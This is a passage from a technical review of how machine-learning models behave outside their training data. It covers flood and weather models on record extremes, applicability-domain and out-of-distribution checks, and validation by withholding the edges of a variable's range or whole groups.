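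In the hybrid model, an LSTM only sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, a conventional model that moves water between stores. Under the same three storms, the hybrid's predicted flow rose by 51% when rainfall increased by 39%. Its LSTM also saturates, but the HBV parameters then stop changing and the stores still pass on additional water in proportion. This inductive bias suits the problem, although a proportional response may be too weak if the share of rain that becomes runoff rises.

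The design storms never happened, so they can show which response is physically plausible but not which is accurate. On the recorded weather of the same 201 days, the LSTM's typical error was slightly smaller than the hybrid's (1.08 mm against 1.22 mm). The experiment also changed only the rain, not temperature or sunshine, which can produce combinations of weather that do not occur in nature.

Real floods give some support to the hybrid approach. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid model with an LSTM at simulating floods hour by hour across the United States. The models had similar overall scores (0.710 for the hybrid and 0.726 for the LSTM). For floods rarer than once in 100 years, the LSTM's typical error in peak height was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third smaller. However, the models used different rainfall data, which may account for some of the gap.

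LSTMs did better in an earlier test. Baste and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Frame and others that left the largest floods out of the training data. On the most extreme events, the LSTM did better than one of two conventional models and only slightly worse than the other.

### A probe with artificial rain

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models of rivers and catchments obey physical laws. One of its 37 probes multiplies the largest storm in an artificial weather record by up to ten and requires at least 10% of the added rain to run off. The soil in the probe's catchment can hold at most 320 mm of water.

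Li and colleagues tested the public weights of an LSTM from the family of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. When they added 526 mm of rain, the LSTM turned 35 mm, or 7%, into runoff. In the same test, a simple model that conserves water exactly turned between 56 and 100% into runoff. A deliberately faulty model that they had built to cap daily runoff at 25 mm turned between 1 and 22% into runoff, so the LSTM behaved much like a model with a cap. The LSTM also had a problem in dry conditions. After two years without rain, it still predicted a nearly constant flow of 0.3 mm a day, which it had probably learned from rivers that never dry up.

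The LSTM failed six of the 11 probes that apply to models that predict only flow. But the probes tested its weights with improvised inputs, not the operational forecasting system. Li and colleagues had to derive inputs such as air pressure from the artificial weather, and they took some catchment attributes from the training average. The catchment and its climate were also invented. The network may therefore have been far outside its training data before any extreme rain fell, so the extreme-rain probe cannot separate the effect of the storm from that of the unfamiliar setting. A hybrid model passed that probe and failed six others, including one in which extra rain should never reduce later flow.

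### Record weather

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks that forecast global weather. They were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

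The records were the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017 in each cell of a global grid for each calendar month. In 2020, land cells outside Antarctica broke heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times.

The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all the data from 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially short ones. The AI models forecast too few records. They also forecast hot records too cool, cold records too warm and windy records too calm, and these errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. They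 attribute the advantage of HRES on records to its physical equations, which also hold for unprecedented weather.

### Judging a forecast only on extreme days

Two replies in October 2026 dispute the conclusion about a cap. They argue that a model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, and that this average must be too low on days selected for being extreme.

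If the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, a perfect forecast of the average is 38 °C. If the record is 40 °C, the temperature passes it on 16% of such days and averages 41.1 °C on those days, so the forecast is 3.1 °C too low on average. It is 4.7 °C too low on days that pass 42 °C and 6.6 °C too low on days that pass 44 °C. The error grows almost linearly with the margin above the record, even though the forecast of the average is perfect and has no upper limit.

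Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this in general. Let μ be the average of the possible outcomes Z, given everything the forecaster knows. Over all days, the expected error of forecasting μ is zero. Keeping only the outcomes above a threshold u discards the lower ones, so

E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0

and raising u can only leave this error unchanged or make it more negative. The proof holds for one forecast situation at a time. Real comparisons pool many situations, so their curves need not follow it exactly.

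The selection effect alone does not explain why HRES did better on the same kind of events. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it represents one possible course of the weather rather than an average. If it were a random draw from the distribution above, its forecasts would also average 38 °C on the days that pass 40 °C, and its typical error would be larger than if it always forecast 38 °C. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about those days, a tendency to forecast extremes too often, or a comparison data set that favoured it.

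Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, and also compared HRES with GraphCast on only the cases where both had forecast a record. This selects cases by forecast rather than by outcome, and HRES still had the smaller error.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities. If a forecast of 38 °C usually preceded temperatures around 41 °C, the method replaces it with a distribution around 41 °C. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. These results are some evidence that the two models have no hard cap on the values they can forecast. The method could not repair such a cap, because it gives every day with the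 same forecast the same distribution. The paper fits the correction on the same year that it scores, so the results measure how much information the forecasts contain, not how accurate corrected forecasts would be in future.

### AI ensembles on heat and wind

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. The forecast probability of a new record is the share of these forecasts that exceed the current one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's ensemble of 50 physics-based runs.

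They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not, so a 30% forecast scores 0.49 if a record occurs and 0.09 if not. The average covers all days, so a model cannot improve its score by forecasting records all the time.

In forecasts of 2022 heat records made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 24% lower Brier score than the physics-based ensemble, and GenCast had a 21% lower one. Correcting the physics-based ensemble statistically, as weather services do, lowered its score by 14%. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI models.

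Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. Their main score adds up Brier scores over all thresholds above the record, so it also measures how well a model forecasts the margin by which a record is broken. For heat two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the record and 55 to 62% better at thresholds two local standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, they scored 2 to 10% better at the record and 26 to 46% better at the higher thresholds.

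The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases in the data passed the highest of these thresholds, and many of them may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain at that threshold came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble by a score that covers the whole forecast distribution. The evidence for cold is stronger because the AI models also did better on the extreme cold that occurred.

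Two days ahead, three of the four AI models forecast record-level wind 16 to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble. Their advantage shrank at longer lead times and for winds further beyond the record. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, two of these three models were about 5% worse than the ensemble. The fourth model, a small version of GenCast, was worse than the ensemble on wind throughout.

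Machine learning models show a similar weakness with tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. Cyclone winds in ERA5 are too weak, so a model can learn to underestimate them from its training data without any failure to extrapolate.

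### Which data count as the truth

No data set gives the exact weather in every grid cell. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of testing the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own analysis, which is the estimate of current weather that each HRES forecast starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and tested every model against both ERA5 and the HRES analysis. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of the 2020 records identified in ERA5.

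| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, the ranking reverses when the reference changes. This also happened when the researchers kept only the cases where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record, so the earlier check by Zhang and colleagues does not settle the matter. For wind, HRES had the smallest error against both references, so the finding that these three AI models are weak on records is firmer for wind than for heat.

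Wessel and colleagues found that the two references often differ on when a record occurs. In 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records on their grid and the HRES analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage, and at three days ahead they forecast records worse than the physics-based ensemble. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, forecast records better than the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but worse when scored against the HRES analysis.

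Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a check that does not depend on either grid, although both gridded data sets also use station data. Against these measurements, the AI models' Brier scores for heat records were 7 to 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 16 to 19% better at 84 hours. These gains are smaller than those measured against the HRES analysis, but they support the conclusion about heat.

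### Local records and familiar weather

A correct forecast of a record does not prove that a weather model can extrapolate. The model's input is the state of the whole atmosphere, while a record is an outcome in one grid cell. As with the drug molecules discussed earlier, a record can follow from a familiar input, and an unfamiliar input need not produce a record.

A local weather record can fall within the range of a global model's training data. The United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time in July 2022, but such temperatures are common in southern Spain, and a global model trains on data from both places. A monthly record can be even more ordinary, since a record temperature for January may be normal for April in the same grid cell. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other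 regions. However, an unusual combination of pressure, wind and humidity can be new to the model without breaking any local record.

Zhang and colleagues count a case as outside the training data whenever a variable exceeds its local training range. The atmosphere as a whole may still resemble the training data, even if that variable is beyond its range for that cell and month. The AI ensembles may therefore have predicted heat records well without extrapolating, and Wessel and colleagues accept that this success does not rule out limits to extrapolation. The LSTM's ceiling applies to every input, whether or not it resembles the training data.

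A more direct test is to remove every example of one kind of event from the training data and retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues cite such a test of FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, which forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them.

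## Measuring whether an input is covered by the training data

Determining whether an input was unfamiliar to a model requires comparing it with the training inputs. This comparison does not use the model's answer, so a confident wrong answer cannot distort it. A record flood or temperature does not by itself show whether the input was unfamiliar.

Many of the usual checks for whether training data covers an input come from chemists, who developed them for models that predict drug activity and other chemical properties, called QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models. Chemists call the set of substances for which a model is reliable its **applicability domain**. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) states that, under international principles adopted in 2004, a QSAR model must have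 a defined domain for regulators to accept it. Many models lack one. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain for 32 models of thyroid hormone disruption, about 37% of those it covered.

Two small data sets are useful for testing the checks, along with x = 8 in the five-point example. The first has 100 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and none at the centre. The second has 200 patients who each took between 0.01 and 1 unit of drug A or drug B, but not both. A patient who takes 0.3 units of each drug, or 1 unit of each, is therefore in an unsupported region.

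### Ranges, hulls and distance from the centre

The simplest check compares each feature with its smallest and largest training values. It flags x = 8 but misses the centre of the ring and both drug combinations, because each of their values lies within the training range for that feature. Some analysts first rotate the axes to the directions in which the data vary most, called principal components. One such direction in the drug data is the total dose, which never exceeds 1 in the training data, so the rotated check flags 1 unit of each drug but still misses 0.3 units of each.

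The convex hull gives the same results on these cases. The centre of the ring and the point with 0.3 units of each drug are weighted averages of training points, so they lie inside the hull. With many features, nearly every new input instead falls outside the hull, even if it is similar to the training data.

The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input is from the mean of the training data, in standard deviations, and takes account of correlations between features:

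D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the vector of feature means and Σ is the feature covariance matrix. In the five-point example, x = 8 has a distance of 4.2, while the furthest training points have a distance of 1.4. The distance is also large for the patient with high LDL and low total cholesterol, because the two features normally rise together.

In the ring example, every training point has a distance of 1.4 and the centre has a distance of 0, so the centre, which has no data, counts as the most typical input possible. Similarly, 0.3 units of each drug has a distance of 0.33 and counts as more typical than any actual patient, since the patients' distances range from about 0.8 to 2.4. With 1 unit of each drug, the distance is 5.2, which is clearly unusual.

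**Leverage** comes from linear regression. If X is the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example and a column of ones, the leverage of a new input x is

h(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

Leverage multiplied by the noise variance is the variance of the regression's fitted value at x. A common warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of model parameters and n the number of training examples. For a straight line through the five points, the warning level is 1.2, and x = 8 has a leverage of 3.8. *Linear Residual Network Modeling for Anti-HIV-1 Activity Prediction* uses this check to decide which new compounds it can make trustworthy predictions for. However, leverage equals (1 + D²)/n, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so it fails in the same cases as that distance.

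### Neighbours, density and classifiers

A **nearest-neighbour** check measures the distance from an input to the closest training example, or the average distance to several of the closest. The centre of the ring is 1 unit from every training point, while neighbouring points on the ring are 0.06 apart. A patient who takes 0.3 units of each drug is 0.3 from the nearest training patient, while most training patients are 0.01 from their neighbours. The check therefore flags all the test cases if the threshold is close to the usual spacing of the data.

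That threshold is hard to choose when some regions have much more data than others, because a distance that is ordinary in a sparse region is large in a dense one. In 2013, Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues proposed giving each training example its own threshold, adapted to the data around it, in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*. A single stray example can also make the region around it look covered.

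Irrelevant features also make distance a less reliable measure of coverage. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical new input is then about 42 from its nearest neighbour. If one of its features is ten standard deviations from the mean, the distance rises to only about 43.

A **density estimate** places a small bump on every training example and adds them up:

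f(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2s²))

The analyst flags inputs whose total is below, for example, the lowest 5% of the values at the training examples. The result depends on the width s. On the ring, with s = 0.2, the estimate is about 20,000 times lower at the centre than on the circle. With s = 1, the bumps merge and the estimate is higher at the centre (0.61) than on the circle (0.47), so the check fails in the same way as the Mahalanobis distance. Density estimates also become impractical with many features because the computation grows too quickly.

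Another check is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, as analysts do to estimate density ratios. The classifier must be flexible, because a linear one cannot separate the centre of the ring from the ring itself, which has the same mean. A high probability of "deployment" does not necessarily mean that an input is uncovered. If x = 4 makes up 20% of the training inputs and 60% of the deployment inputs, and the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, the correct probability is 75%, even though the training data include x = 4. The method also needs a sample of deployment inputs, and the classifier itself has no data near an input unlike anything in either group.

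*QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* lists a variant that needs no deployment inputs. The analyst copies the training table, shuffles the values within each column, and trains a classifier to distinguish real rows from shuffled ones. Shuffling the drug data creates many patients who took both drugs, so the classifier learns to label such rows as shuffled. Shuffling the ring data likewise creates points near the centre of the ring. But shuffled values never leave their original range, and with a single feature the shuffled table contains the same rows as the original, so this method gives no warning at x = 8.

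The table shows which cases each check flags, assuming enough data and well-chosen settings.

| Check | x = 8 | Centre of the ring | 0.3 units of each drug | 1 unit of each drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each feature | yes | no | no | no |
| Convex hull | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mahalanobis distance or leverage | yes | no | no | yes |
| Nearest neighbour | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Density with narrow bumps | yes | yes | yes | yes |
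| Real rows against shuffled rows | no | yes | yes | yes |

### The area of applicability

The nearest-neighbour check doesn't specify how much each feature should count or where to set the threshold. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, derive both from the model and its cross-validation. They work on environmental maps, where a model learns from field samples and predicts values for every location. For example, one global map of soil nematodes includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data contained no samples from either.

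Their method has five steps.

1. Subtract the training mean from each feature and divide by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance in the trained model. For a random forest, this is the increase in squared error when someone shuffles that feature's values.
3. Find the distance from the new input to the nearest training example.
4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training examples. The result is the **dissimilarity index**.
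5. Calculate the same index for every training example, using only examples from other cross-validation folds as neighbours. (Folds are the parts into which the analyst splits the data, each serving once as test data.) Remove outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The largest remaining value is the threshold.

The **area of applicability** consists of all inputs whose index does not exceed the threshold. The reasoning is that cross-validation measured the error only for examples this close to the data, so its result should not apply to inputs further away.

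In the five-point example, scaling and weighting cancel out because there is only one feature. The distances between the ten pairs of inputs add up to 20, so the average is 2. The nearest example to x = 8 is 4 units away, which gives an index of 4/2 = 2. If each fold contains one example, every training point has an index of 1/2 = 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.5, and the area of applicability runs from −1 to 5.

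The area depends on the choice of folds. If the folds are {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}, the distances are longer, and the area extends to x = 7. A fully grown tree's cross-validation error (root mean square) also rises, from 4.1 to 8.0, because the tree has to predict further from its data. A larger area therefore comes with a weaker claim about accuracy. If only the examples at x = 0 and x = 4 remain, the empty middle counts as covered, but the cross-validation error is 16. These errors are averages and do not limit the error at any one input. At x = 7, the tree's prediction of 16 would be wrong by 33 if the labels are still the squares of x.

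### How well the index tracks the true error

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks. They computed 81 artificial maps of Europe from climate variables, so they knew the true value in each of about 82,000 grid cells. They trained random forests on 25 to 100 random locations. The true error agreed on average with the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability and was considerably larger outside it.

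In one example with 50 locations, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The index was highest in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway. Its correlation with the true error across the map was 0.71, compared with 0.62 without importance weights. The spread between the forest's trees had a quite different pattern from the error.

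The index is worse at predicting the size of the error at a particular place inside the area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma's estimates of this error, based on cross-validation results, accounted for only 21% of the variation in the true error on average. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) also reports that cross-validation results match a map's true accuracy better when the map is limited to this area.

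The simulations favour the method because the climate variables determined the outcome almost completely, so most errors came from missing coverage. With real data, errors also come from noise and missing predictors, so the index should be less closely related to the error. A high index need not mean a large error, because the outcome may hardly change outside the range of the training data.

The index also depends on how the analyst expresses the features. If the five-point model receives x² instead of x, the index at x = 8 rises from 2 to 6, and with log(x + 1) it falls to 0.75, although a decision tree predicts 16 in all three cases. The preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) lists this dependence among the open problems. Whether an input is covered can also depend on which features the analyst includes.

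The index leaves out any feature that never varied in training. If all measurements took place at 20 °C, for example, the standard deviation of temperature is zero and the model cannot give temperature any importance. A prediction at 30 °C can then count as fully covered.

The exact border of the area is partly a convention. The preprint set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training values instead of the largest value excluding outliers, which lowered it from 0.64 to 0.59 in the example with 50 locations. The threshold also depends on the software. Mahoney's *waywiser* (2023) rescales the features separately within each fold, so that test examples do not influence the scaling, and gets slightly higher thresholds than Meyer and Pebesma's program.

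### Counting similar examples

The index treats an input next to one isolated training example the same as an input next to fifty. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the training examples within the threshold distance of the input. In the five-point example with a threshold distance of 1, the count is 3 at x = 3, 1 at x = 5 and 0 at x = 8. A count of 0 means the input is outside the area of applicability.

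They tested the count on an artificial map of Europe with 100 training locations, either spread at random or grouped in ten clusters. As before, they used the cross-validation results to estimate the error at different places. For the random locations, estimates from the index explained 57% of the variation in the true error, and estimates from the count explained 74%. For the clustered locations, the figures were 40% and 71%. Inside the area of applicability, places with a low count had errors above the cross-validation error, and places with a high count had much smaller errors. In some parts of the clustered map, however, estimates from the count were far too high.

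In a map of plant species in South America, made by a model trained on 703 real locations, the western Amazon had a low index but also a low count, so the predictions there are based on only a few similar examples. A prediction with a low count can still be good, since one example may be enough where noise is low and the outcome changes slowly.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

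Researchers call the general task **out-of-distribution detection**. A detector is trained only on familiar inputs and must later recognise unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper on when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if a single procedure comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a specified set.

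Detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if the detector must handle every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because some pairs overlap and no rule can sort an input that both distributions produce. Ruling out overlap is often not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that different situations need different methods. They also show that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

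*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general if the only assumption is that they do not overlap with familiar ones. This holds even if any detector is allowed and the amount of data needed can vary from one distribution to another. For example, however many numbers between 0 and 4 a detector has seen, it has not seen others between them, and each of these could be familiar or unfamiliar.

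Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The paper's procedure rejects an input if at least one permitted pair of distributions that fits the sample would make it unfamiliar, and accepts it otherwise. Under the distance assumption, it accepts everything within τ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour check. With τ = 1, it accepts the numbers from −1 to 5 in the five-point example, the same interval as the area of applicability. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the data grow. But familiar data alone cannot confirm the value of τ. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the density of either kind cannot change abruptly.

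### Images and text

The distance between raw images is a poor measure of familiarity, because moving a photograph a few pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows. Detectors therefore usually compare the features that a trained network computes in one of its late layers. For text, the features are the numbers a language model uses to represent a passage. The separation that the theory requires may exist between features even if it does not exist between pixels.

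One common detector calculates the mean features of each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, then takes the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the closest class mean. A single mean for all classes might lie between them, where there are no examples, and inputs near it would wrongly appear to be covered. Other detectors measure the distance from the input to the nearest training examples in feature space.

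Checks that measure distance between a model's features depend on the model as well as the input. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may discard information that does not help with that task. If it gives a fox almost the same features as a dog, the distance will be small and the check will wrongly count the fox as covered by the training data.

### Generative models and flow-based scores

Some generative models calculate a probability density for a whole image, but a high density doesn't reliably show that the training data cover that image. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

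One reason is that a point can have high density without being typical. Take 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all of them are 0, about e⁵⁰⁰ times as high as at a typical sample. Yet samples almost always lie about 32 units from that point, much as the data on the ring lie away from its centre. Simple images with little contrast can be close to such a centre. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) notes that attempts to correct the density for an image's complexity have had limited success.

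One method works with flow matching, a technique now common in robotics and weather forecasting. The model starts from random noise and moves it step by step to a prediction. At each step, a network uses the input, such as today's temperature map, to set the direction and speed. Training favours straight paths, and because networks tend to learn smooth functions, even an impossible input leads along an almost straight path to a plausible forecast.

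Tsakonas and colleagues train the network to take inefficient paths for unfamiliar inputs. For each training input, a search finds the small alteration that most disturbs the network's steps. An additional penalty pushes the steps for the altered input away from the straight path in speed and direction. The extrapolation score for a new input is the average gap between the path the network takes and a straight line from the start of that path to its end.

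The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ensemble score is the disagreement among three networks. In the last two tests, the model had learned to turn handwritten digits into images of house numbers. Where the table gives two figures, they are for inputs altered by two different methods.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Density, ordinary model | Ensemble | Path score, ordinary model | Path score, new training |
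|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points off a spiral | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.998 |
| Temperature maps with artificial hot spots | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Clothes instead of digits | 0.53 | not tested | 0.53 | 0.96 and 0.99 |
| Japanese characters instead of digits | 0.52 | not tested | 0.51 | 0.86 and 0.89 |

The ordinary path score was close to chance, so the improvement came from the new training. The training hardly changed temperature forecast accuracy, and computing the score takes less than 1% extra time. Tsakonas and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold so that it would reject about 5% of valid inputs. At that threshold, 1.6% of the maps with hot spots went undetected.

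The altered inputs give the network examples to reject, which the detectors in the learnability theorems lack. The results may therefore depend on how closely real unfamiliar inputs resemble the altered ones. The Japanese characters, whose strokes are much like those of digits, were the hardest to detect. The hot spots in the weather test violated the laws of physics, so the test does not show whether the score would rise in a real heatwave beyond the training range.

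## Testing a model outside its data before deployment

A coverage check shows whether an input is far from the training data, but not how wrong the model will be there. To estimate errors, analysts usually train the model on a random share of the examples and test it on the rest. This random split cannot reveal a failure to extrapolate, because the test inputs come from the same region as the training inputs. In the five-point example, the squares and the curve that levels off at 16 both have zero error on every split, so no split can show which is right at x = 8.

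*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* proves a limit on what any test within the training range can achieve. Suppose two candidate relations differ by ε (as a root mean square) over that range, and the analyst has n readings whose noise has a standard deviation of σ. For at least one of the two candidates, any method of choosing between them will be right with a probability of at most

Φ(√n · ε / (2σ))

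where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the sine and its Taylor polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With 1,000 readings and a noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, which is little better than tossing a coin. It reaches 97.5% only at about 73,000 readings, although the two curves soon diverge outside the range.

The limit imposes no constraint when noise is small, but cross-validation can still choose badly. The same paper ran 300 trials on data generated from a sine function, comparing four sets of input features: sine and cosine, polynomials of degree seven and degree nine, and x alone. Cross-validation chose sine and cosine in 81.3% of the trials and a polynomial in the rest. Choosing by the error just outside the training range selected sine and cosine in every trial. However, the candidates included the correct features, and this method needs some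 data from outside the range.

### Withholding one end of a variable

Analysts can get test data from outside the training range by leaving one end of a variable's range out of training. The table shows the results for four models trained on x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and tested on x = 4, where the outcome is 16.

| Model | Prediction at x = 4 | Error | Prediction at x = 8 after training on all five points |
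|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, length scale 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Fully grown tree | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Line through the last two points | 14 | 2 | 44 |
| Polynomial of lowest degree | 16 | 0 | 64 |

The polynomial does better on this test, but the test only covers predictions one unit beyond the training data. Testing four units out would leave only x = 0 to train on. The polynomial would still pass the one-unit test if the true curve levelled off after x = 4.

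The withheld part must also be wide enough for the candidates to separate. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* shows that if two candidates differ by ε within the range and move apart at a rate of at least r beyond its edge, they differ by at least ε over a withheld strip of width √3·ε/r. If they differ by 0.1 within the range and separate by 0.5 per unit, a strip about 0.35 wide is enough.

Testing a model on data withheld from one end of the range can reveal errors that tests within the training range miss. In the paper, models were trained to predict the orbital periods of 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then tested on 481 planets further out. A neural network's error rose from 6.9% within the training range to 79.0% beyond it. Linear regression on logarithms had an error of 4.2% within the range and 3.8% beyond it, because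 Kepler's third law is a straight line in logarithms.

Points withheld from the edge of the data can also guide the choice of a model's settings. Garcia and Naets (2025), in *Beyond Limits*, propose **leave-boundary-out**, which compares candidate models on withheld boundary points instead of random ones. They tested it on synthetic data and four engineering problems. The selected models extrapolated better than those chosen with an ordinary split and were usually simpler.

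A simpler model can extrapolate better than one that fits the data more closely. Suppose the true function is x², sampled at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and noise raises the last reading from 9 to 9.5. A cubic fits all four points exactly, and the best-fitting quadratic comes within 0.08 of each. At x = 4, where the true value is 16, the cubic predicts 18 and the quadratic 17.1, so the cubic's error is almost twice as large.

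The method helped most with models that use radial basis function kernels, such as the squared-exponential kernel, and narrowed the gap between them and methods that search for a trend. This is consistent with the behaviour of Gaussian processes, where length scales that fit the five points equally well gave predictions from 6.0 to 47.9 at x = 8.

The trade-off was lower accuracy within the range of the data. If nearly all future inputs will fall inside that range, an ordinary split is the better choice. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), a study of how long fusion reactors hold their heat, compromises by scoring candidate models on both random validation data and an "inner edge" of the training set, with a weight of 0.5 fixed in advance. It uses the outermost data only once, to report the final model's error. The paper notes that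 this method calibrates a model for one known direction of extrapolation and does not detect other kinds of shift.

### Withholding a whole group

A new hospital or a new type of machine can change many inputs at once. Analysts can simulate this by leaving every example from one hospital or machine type out of the training data.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* trained an image network to find tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. On other patches from the same hospitals, the network gave a tumour patch a higher score than a normal one 99.8% of the time. On patches from a hospital outside the training data, it did so 75.4% of the time, a drop that a random split of the data would not have shown. Hospitals stain their samples differently, and converting all patches to one set of stain colours raised that figure to 98.4%.

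Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, withheld a whole type of ship from training. They predicted the annual fuel use that ships reported to the European Union for 2019 to 2021, with 2,443 yearly records for dry bulk carriers, which transport loose cargo such as ore, and 1,036 for container ships. The inputs were the ships' characteristics and summaries of their hourly positions and speeds. The models ranged from an engineering formula to random forests, boosted trees and linear regressions with no fixed formula. In between were regressions that re-estimated the engineering formula's coefficients and hybrids that used machine learning to correct the formula.

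The researchers first trained the models on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on data from 2021. The formula overestimated the total fuel use of bulk carriers by 6.5%, and every fitted model was within a few per cent of the actual total. The flexible machine learning models also had the smallest errors for individual ships, so an analyst with only this test would probably have chosen one of them.

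The ranking changed when the models were trained on one type of ship and tested on the other. Versions of the formula with only two fitted numbers stayed within a few per cent in both directions. The flexible models did worst, and the tree-based ones predicted far too little fuel for container ships and far too much for bulk carriers. Averaging training outcomes would produce these errors, since the container ships in the sample burned about 6,000 tonnes a year and the bulk carriers about 1,300.

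These errors are for total fuel use, so an overestimate for one ship can cancel an underestimate for another. The study also covers only two types of ship, so it gives just two results, which may not hold for tankers or ferries.

### Sweeping one input past its range

In a sweep test, the analyst changes one input step by step, beyond its observed range if necessary, and compares the model's response with established theory. The test doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. The design storms that hydrologists gave to flood models are an example.

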